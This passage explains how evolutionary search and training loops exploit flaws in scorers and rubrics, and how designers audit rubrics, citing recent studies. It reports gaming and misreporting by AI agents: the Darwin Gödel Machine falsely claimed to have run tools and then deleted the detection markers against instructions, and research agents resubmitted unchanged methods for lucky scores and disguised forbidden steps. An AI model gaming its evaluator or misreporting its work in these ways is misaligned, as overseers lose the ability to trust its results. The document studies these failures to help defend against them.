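The optimiser receives a number, whatever rule combines the points. Some systems raise that number over dozens or hundreds of rounds. In each round, as in the evolutionary search described earlier, a program picks a parent from the existing versions, a language model modifies it, and an evaluator scores the result. Versions that score well enough can become parents in later rounds.

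Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, write this loop down for searches over programs. The search starts from a program x₀ and produces n more, and an evaluator f gives each one a score. At the end the search returns

result = whichever of x₀, x₁, …, xₙ has the highest f

Organon is an agent that can also rewrite most of the loop while it runs, including how it picks parents and what it tells its helper agents. Because f stays fixed, the agent can get better at searching but can't correct a flaw in what it searches for. (Some newer systems let the evaluator change too.)

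### What repetition does to scoring errors

Suppose the judge accepts "keep an eye on her" as advice on when to seek urgent care. With best-of-n, one parent may get one bad reply. But if a search is improving the chatbot's prompt, one version may tell the chatbot to end every reply with that phrase. Each reply then earns 4 undeserved points, so the search selects this version and uses it to generate later versions, which inherit the line. Versions that drop the line score lower, so the search tends to discard them.

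*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily errors get into such a loop. The researchers had GPT-5.4 revise eight modules of the code that runs an open-source programming agent. Two people checked the revisions and kept 470, of which 217 changed what the code did and 253 didn't. The project's own tests rejected only 25.3 per cent of the behaviour-changing revisions. Tests that the researchers had generated to catch small changes rejected 59.9 per cent, along with 4.0 per cent of the revisions that didn't change behaviour. If an agent proposes three behaviour-changing revisions and the chances of catching them are independent, at least one gets through and is inherited by every later version 98 per cent of the time with the project's tests and 79 per cent of the time with the generated tests.

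Repeated selection also preserves lucky scores. The highest score in any selection is partly due to error, as the earlier calculation showed, and in a loop later versions have to beat that inflated score. Suppose 80 versions of a coding agent are equally good, each with a 20 per cent chance of solving any task. If each attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will score about 33 per cent. A later version with a 28 per cent chance of solving any task would beat that score only about one time in seven, so a search that keeps only the highest-scoring version would usually discard a real improvement. If each version attempted 200 tasks, the luckiest would score about 27 per cent.

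*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each round, a parent agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent joins an archive if it can still edit software. After 80 rounds, the success rate on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, had risen from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent and the best one 30.7. The best agent's score was about 7 points lower than on the 50 tasks, while the starting agent's barely changed, so the gain was nearly a third smaller.

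A gain of 16.5 points is still large, and the improvements partly carried over to other tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, improved its score on that benchmark from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. It also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, which it had not used in its search. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

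The system guards against lucky scores in two ways. It tests promising agents on more tasks, up to 200 on SWE-bench, and it gives every agent in the archive, not just the current leader, some chance of becoming a parent. A high score raises that chance, and having many offspring lowers it. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents, so a search that required each agent to at least match its parent would have ended that line. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure taken over an agent's whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

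### Proofs, programs and reviewers

The name "Gödel machine" comes from a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such a proof rules out changes that only look better because of a lucky test result. But Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can prove this about changes to a practical agent. For example, a new testing tool may help one model and confuse another. They test each change instead.

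AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, also score candidates by running them. FunSearch found new cap sets, which are collections of points in a special grid with no three in a line. A short program can check every group of three points and count the points in the set. Mathematicians want larger valid sets, so in this kind of problem the proxy is nearly the same as the target quality.

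Running code doesn't always bring them this close. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may exploit rounding errors or leaked test data. It also warns about objectives of the form

objective = score − w × penalty

If breaking a memory limit adds 10 to the score and incurs a penalty of 2, a penalty weight of 3 leaves the rule-breaking program 4 points ahead. A gain in one part of the score again compensates for a failure in another, even though no language model is judging. The guide recommends a much larger weight and, if that fails, an explicit instruction that such solutions are invalid. It also says choosing the weights of sub-scores may take two or three trial runs.

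The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024, proposes machine-learning research, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its automated reviewer is a language model that applies written criteria from the review form of NeurIPS, a leading conference. The reviewer scores each paper's soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The designers suggested feeding these reviews into later rounds of work, which would make the form part of the loop's evaluator. Unlike the program that checks a cap set, the reviewer reads a description of the work. A paper could therefore score higher for soundness by claiming a control experiment that nobody ran, and later papers could make similar false claims.

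### When the agent can change the scorer

Best-of-n only chooses among finished answers, but an agent that edits code may also be able to edit whatever produces its score. Zhang and colleagues observed this in 2025. Their agent sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, for instance to run tests. They set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce these false claims and scored each version with a function that checked for special markers in the agent's logs. One version removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score because the function could no longer detect false claims. The function relied on logs that the agent's own code produced, so the agent could raise its score without changing the function.

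This happened with older models, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. Explicit prohibitions help to some extent. In preliminary experiments, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) found that research agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, however, cheated despite being told not to.

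Li and colleagues also tested whether language models can find such cheating afterwards. They assembled 169 records of research agents at work, 41 with cheating that occurred naturally and 128 with cheating they inserted. A typical record contains 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed commands and false alarms. Every record contained cheating, so the test doesn't show how often a monitor would flag an agent that hadn't cheated.

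### An agent that scores well when others fail

A loop can also reward an agent for making other systems fail. In AutoBenchmark, from the same paper, an agent writes a benchmark for AI research agents, then revises it over ten rounds. Solver agents attempt the benchmark's ten tasks in every round, and a lower average score counts as better, because a benchmark on which every model scores near 100 doesn't separate strong models from weak ones.

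Difficulty is a poor proxy for usefulness by itself, because the easiest way to make every solver fail is to write impossible tasks. Broken graders and missing files also produce low scores. Li and colleagues therefore require the agent to supply a reference solution that scores at least 0.9 with the real grader. A model judge then checks each version of the benchmark:

- *Construct validity*: whether the tasks measure the ability they are meant to measure.
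- *Correctness*: whether the tasks and their grading are right.
- *Feasibility*: whether a solver could do what the tasks require.
- *Usefulness*: whether the benchmark is worth having.
- *Overall*: a verdict on the whole benchmark.

A version that fails any of the five checks can't become a parent. The next round builds on the approved version with the lowest solver score.

The agent may also write tasks that are hard only for the solvers in its loop. Li and colleagues test for this with outside solvers whose results the agent never sees. They run Nvidia's Nemotron after every round and Claude Opus 5 on the final choice.

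In the fifth round of one run, the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the main solver, fell to 47.4, its lowest so far, but the tasks failed the judge's feasibility check. The loop went back to the version from the third round, and by the eighth round the score had fallen to 43.5 with all five checks passed. That version was also hard for Nemotron, the solver outside the loop, which scored 39.1. The judge also caught faults that made tasks too easy. In one version, for instance, solvers could read files that contained the answers.

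The agent did much better with detailed human direction. Claude Opus 5 scored as follows on the final benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Human direction | Opus 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | none | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | one sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | detailed instructions and selected sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | one sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | detailed instructions and selected sources | 84.4 |

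The question in Rebuttal Bench is whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench involves proposing research ideas, and those that earlier studies have ruled out are marked down.

The 98.0 comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, so part of the 32-point difference between the unaided benchmark and the hardest one may be due to the subject. Comparing one-sentence and detailed instructions on the same subject avoids this problem and gives smaller differences, of 17 and 6 points. Even these differences don't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the researchers also supplied source material in the detailed setting.

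In a third benchmark, on bugs that quietly spoil model training, Muse Spark still scored above 92 after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies. Muse Spark's score fell to 88.1 in the copy that continued unaided, and to 64.2 in the one that received three instructions on how to build the tasks, such as giving the solver a job that takes several hours.

Muse Spark wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the quality of the benchmark. If it misjudges what makes a task feasible, the same error could affect both the tasks and the check on them. Testing with outside solvers wouldn't reveal this, since they too would fail an impossible task.

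### Gains that appeared outside the score

Fixed scores have also produced improvements that also appeared on other measures. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used reinforcement learning instead of an evolving archive, and human experts assessed the result. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, so nobody wrote the rubrics by hand. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to write a research plan for each goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans using the criteria, which the policy couldn't see.

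A criterion earned its point only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words. In early trials without that limit, the plans grew much longer.

Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the trained and the original model for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal.

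| Question | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| More thorough and sound | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts' average rating of the plans rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale. They also considered 84 per cent of the criteria necessary for a good plan. Their judgments are better evidence than another model's score, although they assessed only the plans and nobody carried out the research.

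The losses on clarity and feasibility match a fault in the grader. During training, the frozen copy's scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in the reward, fell. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge at around step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. The reward for Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy had no word limit, and the policy's answers became almost three times as long. Goel and colleagues' word limit and guidelines may explain their better results, but the two studies also used different tasks and evaluators.

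Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the full loop. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and built on each other's results. Three to five benchmarks measured the fault, and on each one the agents received

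fraction closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was the *geometric mean* of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. With this rule, gains on other benchmarks can't make up for a benchmark on which a method made no progress. For example, a method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0. A method that closes half the gap on all three benchmarks gets 0.5 by either measure. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's score on tests of mathematics, knowledge or instruction-following.

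Chen and colleagues kept several measures out of the loop:

- For each fault, the agents never saw one of the benchmarks. The method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults.
- Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations, tested the chosen methods. They did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and length of conversation.
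- The researchers repeated the chosen methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

The researchers had used the unseen benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a fully independent test of those methods. They did not use the Petri results to select anything. When they let the agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the gains didn't generalise.

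The agents also outperformed people, though on unequal terms. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each fault. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception and the researchers 20 per cent. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards.

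Some agents tried to exploit that noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these were such reruns. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step in their proposal. Only one cheating attempt, a rerun, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Unlike the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers, these agents submitted a trained model to a separate evaluator, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data.

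In a further experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Here the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri couldn't also serve as an independent test. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that existing benchmarks or audits can measure.

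### What the score leaves open

Two programs with the same score can differ in ways that the score doesn't measure. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, studied what determines these differences. They gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values, which it reread at the start of every round. The statement was part of the agent's instructions and wasn't used to compute the score.

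The four statements came from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. They expressed openness, which favours bold changes; conservation, which favours caution; self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power; and self-transcendence, which covers concern for others. One control group received no value statement, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. Each group completed ten runs on each of six programming tasks, with 15 rounds per run. A separate program scored the results on data kept outside the agent's workspace.

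Liang and colleagues compared the groups with Cliff's delta:

δ = chance that a run with the values scores higher − chance that the comparison run scores higher

| Instructions | δ against no values, all tasks |
|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 |
| Conservation | −0.27 |

The results for self-enhancement and the irrelevant text could easily be due to chance. In a direct comparison of openness with conservation, δ was +0.58, so a run with openness would beat one with conservation about 79 per cent of the time if there were no ties. Results on single tasks need more caution, because even the irrelevant text lowered scores significantly in the game 2048.

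Openness runs also produced longer and more complex code than runs with no values on all six tasks, and conservation runs produced shorter code. On a programming-contest problem, every conservation run kept a column-based search method, while every openness run adopted a more flexible one. Language models that reviewed the code for this problem and for a circle-packing task rated the openness programs as harder to maintain on average. The score didn't include maintainability, so it didn't penalize programs for being harder to maintain.

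The values mattered less when the agent had fewer choices. In the game 2048, the gap between the best and worst groups was 1.81 standard deviations when the agent could rewrite the whole program, and 0.70 when it could only adjust the settings of a fixed program.

Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their values on the contest problem. The differences between groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size, as openness scored lower than before and conservation scored higher. Most of the revised statements became advice about that task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

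## Testing a rubric before and during optimisation

A training run will expose many of a rubric's faults, but only after the policy has learned to exploit them. A designer can look for those faults beforehand, first by having people read the rubric, then through attacks and trial training runs. A rubric that passes one check may still fail the next. The fever rubric is put through all of these checks below, and its designer repairs each fault before moving on.

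### Review by people who did not write the rubric

The author of a criterion knows what it was meant to say, so other people should read it first. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple statistic for such reviews. Each reviewer says whether a criterion is essential, and then

content validity ratio = (number who say "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If all five reviewers call criterion A (urgent care) essential, its ratio is 1. If only one reviewer calls criterion E (the friendly close) essential, its ratio is −0.6. The ratio covers only criteria already on the list, so the designer must also ask what is missing. A paediatric nurse would probably point out that the fever rubric doesn't mention the baby's age, and the designer would then add a criterion for it.

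*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* replaces the reviewers with five simulated experts, each a language model with a short professional profile. To test this statistic and related ones, the researchers planted known faults, such as vague wording or duplicate criteria, in 60 rubrics written by human experts. A simple classifier using 17 statistics identified the type of fault in 75.0 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the task and the rubric, was right in 56.7 per cent and recognised 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as sound. But the classifier used the difference between each damaged rubric and its intact original, which a designer wouldn't have.

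Reviewers who read only a rubric's wording can miss bad weights. When the researchers moved points from core criteria to minor ones without changing the wording, 16 of the 17 statistics showed no clear change. In separate checks on the weights, 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more points to criteria that a simulated expert panel considered less essential. On average, an answer could fail a core criterion and still keep 95 per cent of the score. Real experts might disagree with the simulated ones about which criteria are core.

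Measures of rubric quality can also be gamed. Merging several criteria into one made the rubrics look more relevant on average because a merged criterion covers more of the task, but merged criteria are harder to judge.

### Agreement between judges

A sensible criterion can still be ambiguous, and having several judges score the same replies reveals this. Suppose a criterion requires a reply to name likely causes. One judge gives credit for "probably a virus", but another wants at least two causes. The designer then rewrites the criterion to require at least two.

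Autorubric, a toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch, automates this check. It sends each criterion to each judge separately, requires a short explanation with every verdict and allows "cannot assess" as an answer. It then reports how well the judges agree with each other, or with human labels if available, and what the calls cost. In a test on 65 research questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict 78.5 per cent of the time. They disagreed on 27.9 per cent of verdicts about critical analysis but 14 to 15 per cent of those about depth or listing items, so the designer can see which criteria need work.

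Scores for single criteria also reveal errors that an average hides. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of replies correctly 81 per cent of the time. It caught 70 per cent of the replies labelled too brief but only 14 per cent of those labelled too wordy, so a developer could not rely on it to penalise padding. Taking a majority vote among several copies of the model raised its overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

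Comparing judges with one another misses mistakes that they all share, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that "consistency cannot establish construct validity". Autorubric leaves the designer to choose the criteria and weights, and describes checking whether the criteria measure what they are supposed to measure as an open problem.

### Known good and bad replies

The designer next scores replies whose correct ranking is undisputed. The fever rubric fails this check because a reply with only the urgent-care advice scores below a reply with everything except that advice, so the designer puts a gate on A, the urgent-care criterion.

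A useful collection of test answers contains several kinds of bad answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses answers that discuss the method but never reach a result, fluent answers to a different question, confidently wrong answers, and answers that use tricks for gaining undeserved credit found in an earlier search.

Public datasets of paired responses labelled with people's preferences allow the same check on a larger scale. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) derived general-purpose criteria from four such datasets, then kept only those that usually favoured the preferred response. A criterion about length, for example, may distinguish between the responses in many pairs but favour the one people rejected half the time. With the selected criteria, judges picked the preferred response in 68.6 per cent of new pairs, up from 65.0 per cent. However,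 the smallest of the three judges did worse with the selected criteria than with no rubric, so the comparison should always include a no-rubric baseline.

Known examples can't reveal a failure that nobody has seen yet.

### Edits that should or should not change the score

The designer changes one thing in a reply and scores it again, as in ProRubric's edit tests. For example, a reply might tell the parent of a six-week-old with a fever to see a doctor today. The designer changes "today" to "this week", and the score stays the same because criterion A only requires the reply to say when to seek care. The designer then adds the correct timing to the criterion.

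Developers can also test a rubric by editing it. Roy and colleagues reworded criteria without changing their meaning and compared the scores before and after. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across the rubrics they tested, so rewording alone often changed which answers scored higher. A sensitivity analysis changes the weights instead and compares the scores in the same way.

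Edit tests only cover replies similar to those the designer already has, but an optimised reply may differ from all of them in many ways at once.

### An adversary that seeks points for bad answers

An adversarial test starts from the rubric and looks for poor answers that pass it. *Rubricon* (2026) prompts a model for the weakest plausible answer that still passes every criterion, telling it to do no more than each one requires. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses the quality of such answers to measure the rubric's coverage. If even a deliberately poor answer has to be decent to pass, the rubric has few gaps. In that experiment GPT-4o both wrote and rated the answers, so it could have missed ways in which its own answers exploited the rubric.

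An attacker testing the repaired fever rubric might write a reply that meets every criterion, including the advice to see a doctor today, but then adds that there is no need to go if medicine brings the temperature down. The reply gets full marks, yet it could lead parents to keep a sick newborn at home. The designer then adds a penalty for contradicting the advice to see a doctor urgently.

Roy and colleagues measured how often such attacks work. One model wrote 500 attacks on each criterion, and another scored them. A third, which wasn't given the scores, checked whether each high-scoring answer violated the criterion's purpose. An attack counted as successful if it scored at least 7 out of 10 and the third model classified it as a violation. The table compares their rubrics with those from three earlier methods, Inverse CAI, AgentEval and Auto-Rubric.

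| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Picked the preferred response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, selected by preference | 0.50 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, repaired after attacks | 0.52 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

Inverse CAI and AgentEval have nearly the same agreement but very different attack rates. Selecting criteria by preference improved accuracy but barely reduced the attacks. Repairing criteria, such as by adding score caps or stating what not to reward, reduced the attacks but barely improved accuracy. Auto-Rubric's low attack rate calls for some caution, because its criteria applied to only 3 per cent of prompts in the one collection the researchers checked.

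The researchers call these rates lower bounds because a better attacker might succeed more often. But the rates also include false alarms, which push them up. When three people checked the third model's work, they judged by majority vote that only 72.7 per cent of the violations it reported were real.

### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

These tests are weakest at deciding whether an attack is really a bad answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using tasks where the line between honest and dishonest answers is written down. Each of the 169 tasks supplies a few documents and requires a conclusion that they don't support. A *certificate* lists what an honest answer must say and which claims would be false or unsupported. It is designed for a machine to check, but the machine is another language model, so the check is not a formal proof.

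For each task, a model writes a rubric out of 100 points from the question and documents alone. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer to beat it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a fixed honest one, and Opus 5 compares the attack with the certificate. The rubric fails if

attack's score ≥ honest answer's score, and the attack violates the certificate

In one recorded case, the task was to give a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 20 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention, as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero, and another 30 for giving one figure without hedging. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained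 that the documents gave no basis for a figure, scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks, and on a harder set of 45 on which at least two of three reference models had already failed. These are some of the failure rates:

| Who wrote the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
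| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | – | 64% |
| Rubric copied from the certificate | – | 0% |

The last row shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks, though the result is partly circular because the same certificate decides what counts as a violation. Seven of the eleven models did no better than the generic rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which false claim to make. Roy and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high attack rate on their original rubrics.

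The failure rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificate. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33 per cent with Opus 5 as the checker, 67 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. Nobody has established which rate is closest to the true one, or whether the ranking of the eleven models would hold with a different checker. Changing the judge that scored the answers did not change the verdicts on 60 sampled cases, but only ten of those cases contained a violation.

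The researchers also tested whether the rubric writers merely lacked an instruction. Adding a sentence about rewarding faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the hard tasks from 67 to 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36 to 22 per cent for Opus 5, so an instruction may help but doesn't solve the problem.

In a smaller experiment with no attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing a rubric, and a program kept the highest-scoring answer to each task. The program kept an honest answer on all 13 tasks that had one. It therefore chose a dishonest answer only on the other five tasks, or 28 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. This suggests that an exploitable rubric can still improve answers under mild selection, which fits the earlier argument for moderate optimisation, though 18 tasks is a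 small sample.

### Repairing a rubric before training

RubricArmor uses successful attacks to rewrite the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, begin with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt, with equal weights. Each round then has four steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but seriously fail the task, and names its defect.
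2. A judge scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect, taking earlier attacks and repairs into account.
4. The program accepts the revision if the answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model confirms that the valid criteria have survived.

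In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The researchers measured how often the rubric score picked the better response in nine sets of labelled pairs. Two of the comparisons are controls that remove part of the method:

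| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written once from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects, with no answer written | 71.7% |
| Revised using a passing answer that wasn't meant to be bad | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise the rubric accounts for little of the gain. The control with ordinary answers also left out the quality judge, so it doesn't separate the value of deliberately bad answers from the value of confirming the defects. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer; on one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

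The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 user prompts. Policies trained with repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. They also scored higher on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria played no part in the training:

| Policy | Before training | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
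| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

These gains are modest, and Yang and colleagues call them indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. GPT-4.1 scored the benchmarks and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training verdicts, so the two may share weaknesses. One model also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it fails to recognise dangerous advice, it can't repair the rubric to guard against that advice, and if it wrongly reports a defect, the repair may penalise good answers.

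### Held-out measures during training

The policy may still find an exploit that the attacker missed, so the designer also needs measures that are not part of the reward. A panel that judges outputs without the rubric can reveal missing criteria. The self-internalisation gap can only suggest when to stop optimising.

The designer could give parents twenty seconds to read a fever reply and then ask what they would do first. Suppose the rubric score keeps rising during training while fewer parents give the right answer, because the urgent advice has moved below six paragraphs on thermometers. The rubric has no criterion for length or order, and the earlier replies were too short to show that it needed one.

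The designer must also choose when to stop. In Rao and Callison-Burch's training run, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The designer should use one set of prompts to choose the stopping point and another to produce the reported result, but Rao and Callison-Burch used a single set for both. A designer who keeps revising the rubric until the parents' results improve creates the same problem, because the reading test then becomes part of the selection. This check also comes late, after the developer has paid for the training, and it misses any harm that the chosen measures don't detect.

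### Cost and unforeseen attacks

Model calls are the cheaper part of an audit. The judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's run cost about $12 for 50 training steps, and Qin and colleagues paid $2.99 for the 270 judgements in their comparison of certificate checkers. Costs rise faster with attacks, because a rubric with 20 criteria needs 10,000 attacks at 500 per criterion, and each takes two or three model calls. RubricArmor also needs several calls per round for every prompt, but a developer pays for these calls only once, before training.

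Having people review rubrics is less practical when every prompt has its own. If five reviewers each spent five minutes on every one of the roughly 12,500 medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the review would take about 5,200 person-hours. Reviewing a random sample of 300 would take 125 person-hours and have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one rubric in 100.

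A more basic objection is that an audit covers only the attacks its designers thought of, which is partly true even when a model does the attacking. Qin and colleagues repeated their attacks on Opus 5's rubrics with GPT-5.5 as the attacker. Opus 5 had beaten 16 of the 45 rubrics and GPT-5.5 beat 15. Both beat the same 12, so together they beat 19. Some of the difference may be luck, since each attacker wrote only one answer per rubric. Still, an audit with either attacker alone would have passed rubrics that the other could beat.

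Training also searches differently from an attacker. RubricArmor's attacker gets at most seven rounds on a prompt and can draw only on its earlier attempts at that prompt. In the training runs that followed, the policy wrote 24 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and whatever earned points on one prompt became more likely on the rest. An audit can therefore reveal exploits without proving that none remain. The parents' reading test has the advantage that nobody has to predict the exploit, because the result gets worse whenever parents can't find the urgent advice, however the policy hid it.

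## Fitting rubrics to expert judgement

An audit finds a rubric's faults one at a time. A designer with enough expert verdicts can instead *calibrate* the rubric, adjusting it until its scores predict those verdicts. The designer can change the weights, the function that turns the judge's verdicts into a score, or the wording of the criteria. Experts only have to say which replies are better, and the designer infers from this how much each criterion matters, whereas in pairwise comparison methods such as Saaty's, people compare the criteria directly. A doctor who can't say whether urgent care should be worth 4 points or 7 may still know at once which of two replies she would want a parent to read.

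### Weights from two comparisons

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a lead in score into a probability:

chance that the expert prefers reply i to reply j = σ(score of i − score of j)

Here σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), so equal scores give 50 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The designer then looks for the weights that maximise

sum over judged pairs of log σ(score of preferred reply − score of the other) − α × (w₁² + … + wₖ²)

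The first part is larger when the weights make the experts' choices more probable. The second part, the *regulariser*, penalises large weights, and α sets how strongly.

Suppose a doctor compares two pairs of fever replies. She prefers a reply with only A (urgent care) to one with only B to E (temperature, fluids, likely causes and a friendly close). She also prefers a reply that meets all five criteria to the one with only A. With α at 0.1, the best weights are 1.51 for A and 0.17 for each of the others. Scaled to total ten points, that is 6.9 for A and about 0.8 for each of the others, so A now outweighs the other four combined, which it didn't with its original 4 points. The friendly close gets the same weight as temperature because neither comparison separates them.

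The fitted model gives a 70 per cent chance that the doctor prefers the A-only reply to the one with B to E. With α at 0.01, the proportions between the weights hardly change, but the chance rises to 91 per cent. Without a penalty, no set of weights fits best, because doubling the weights always makes both of her choices more probable under the model.

### From a weighted sum to a network and back

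An expert's overall verdict needn't be a weighted sum of scores for separate qualities. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2024), an early model, therefore uses a small neural network instead. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations with an IT-help chatbot. Eight covered qualities such as conciseness and citation quality, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The network takes the probability GPT-3.5 gave to every possible answer and predicts how a particular person would answer each question. If the network gives ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent, the predicted rating is the average weighted by those probabilities, 2.9.

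Twenty-four professional annotators rated 250 artificial conversations, producing 741 sets of ratings for training. The network shares some parameters across annotators and has others specific to each one. Training covers all nine questions first, then concentrates on satisfaction. For the final test, the annotators talked to the chatbots and rated their own conversations.

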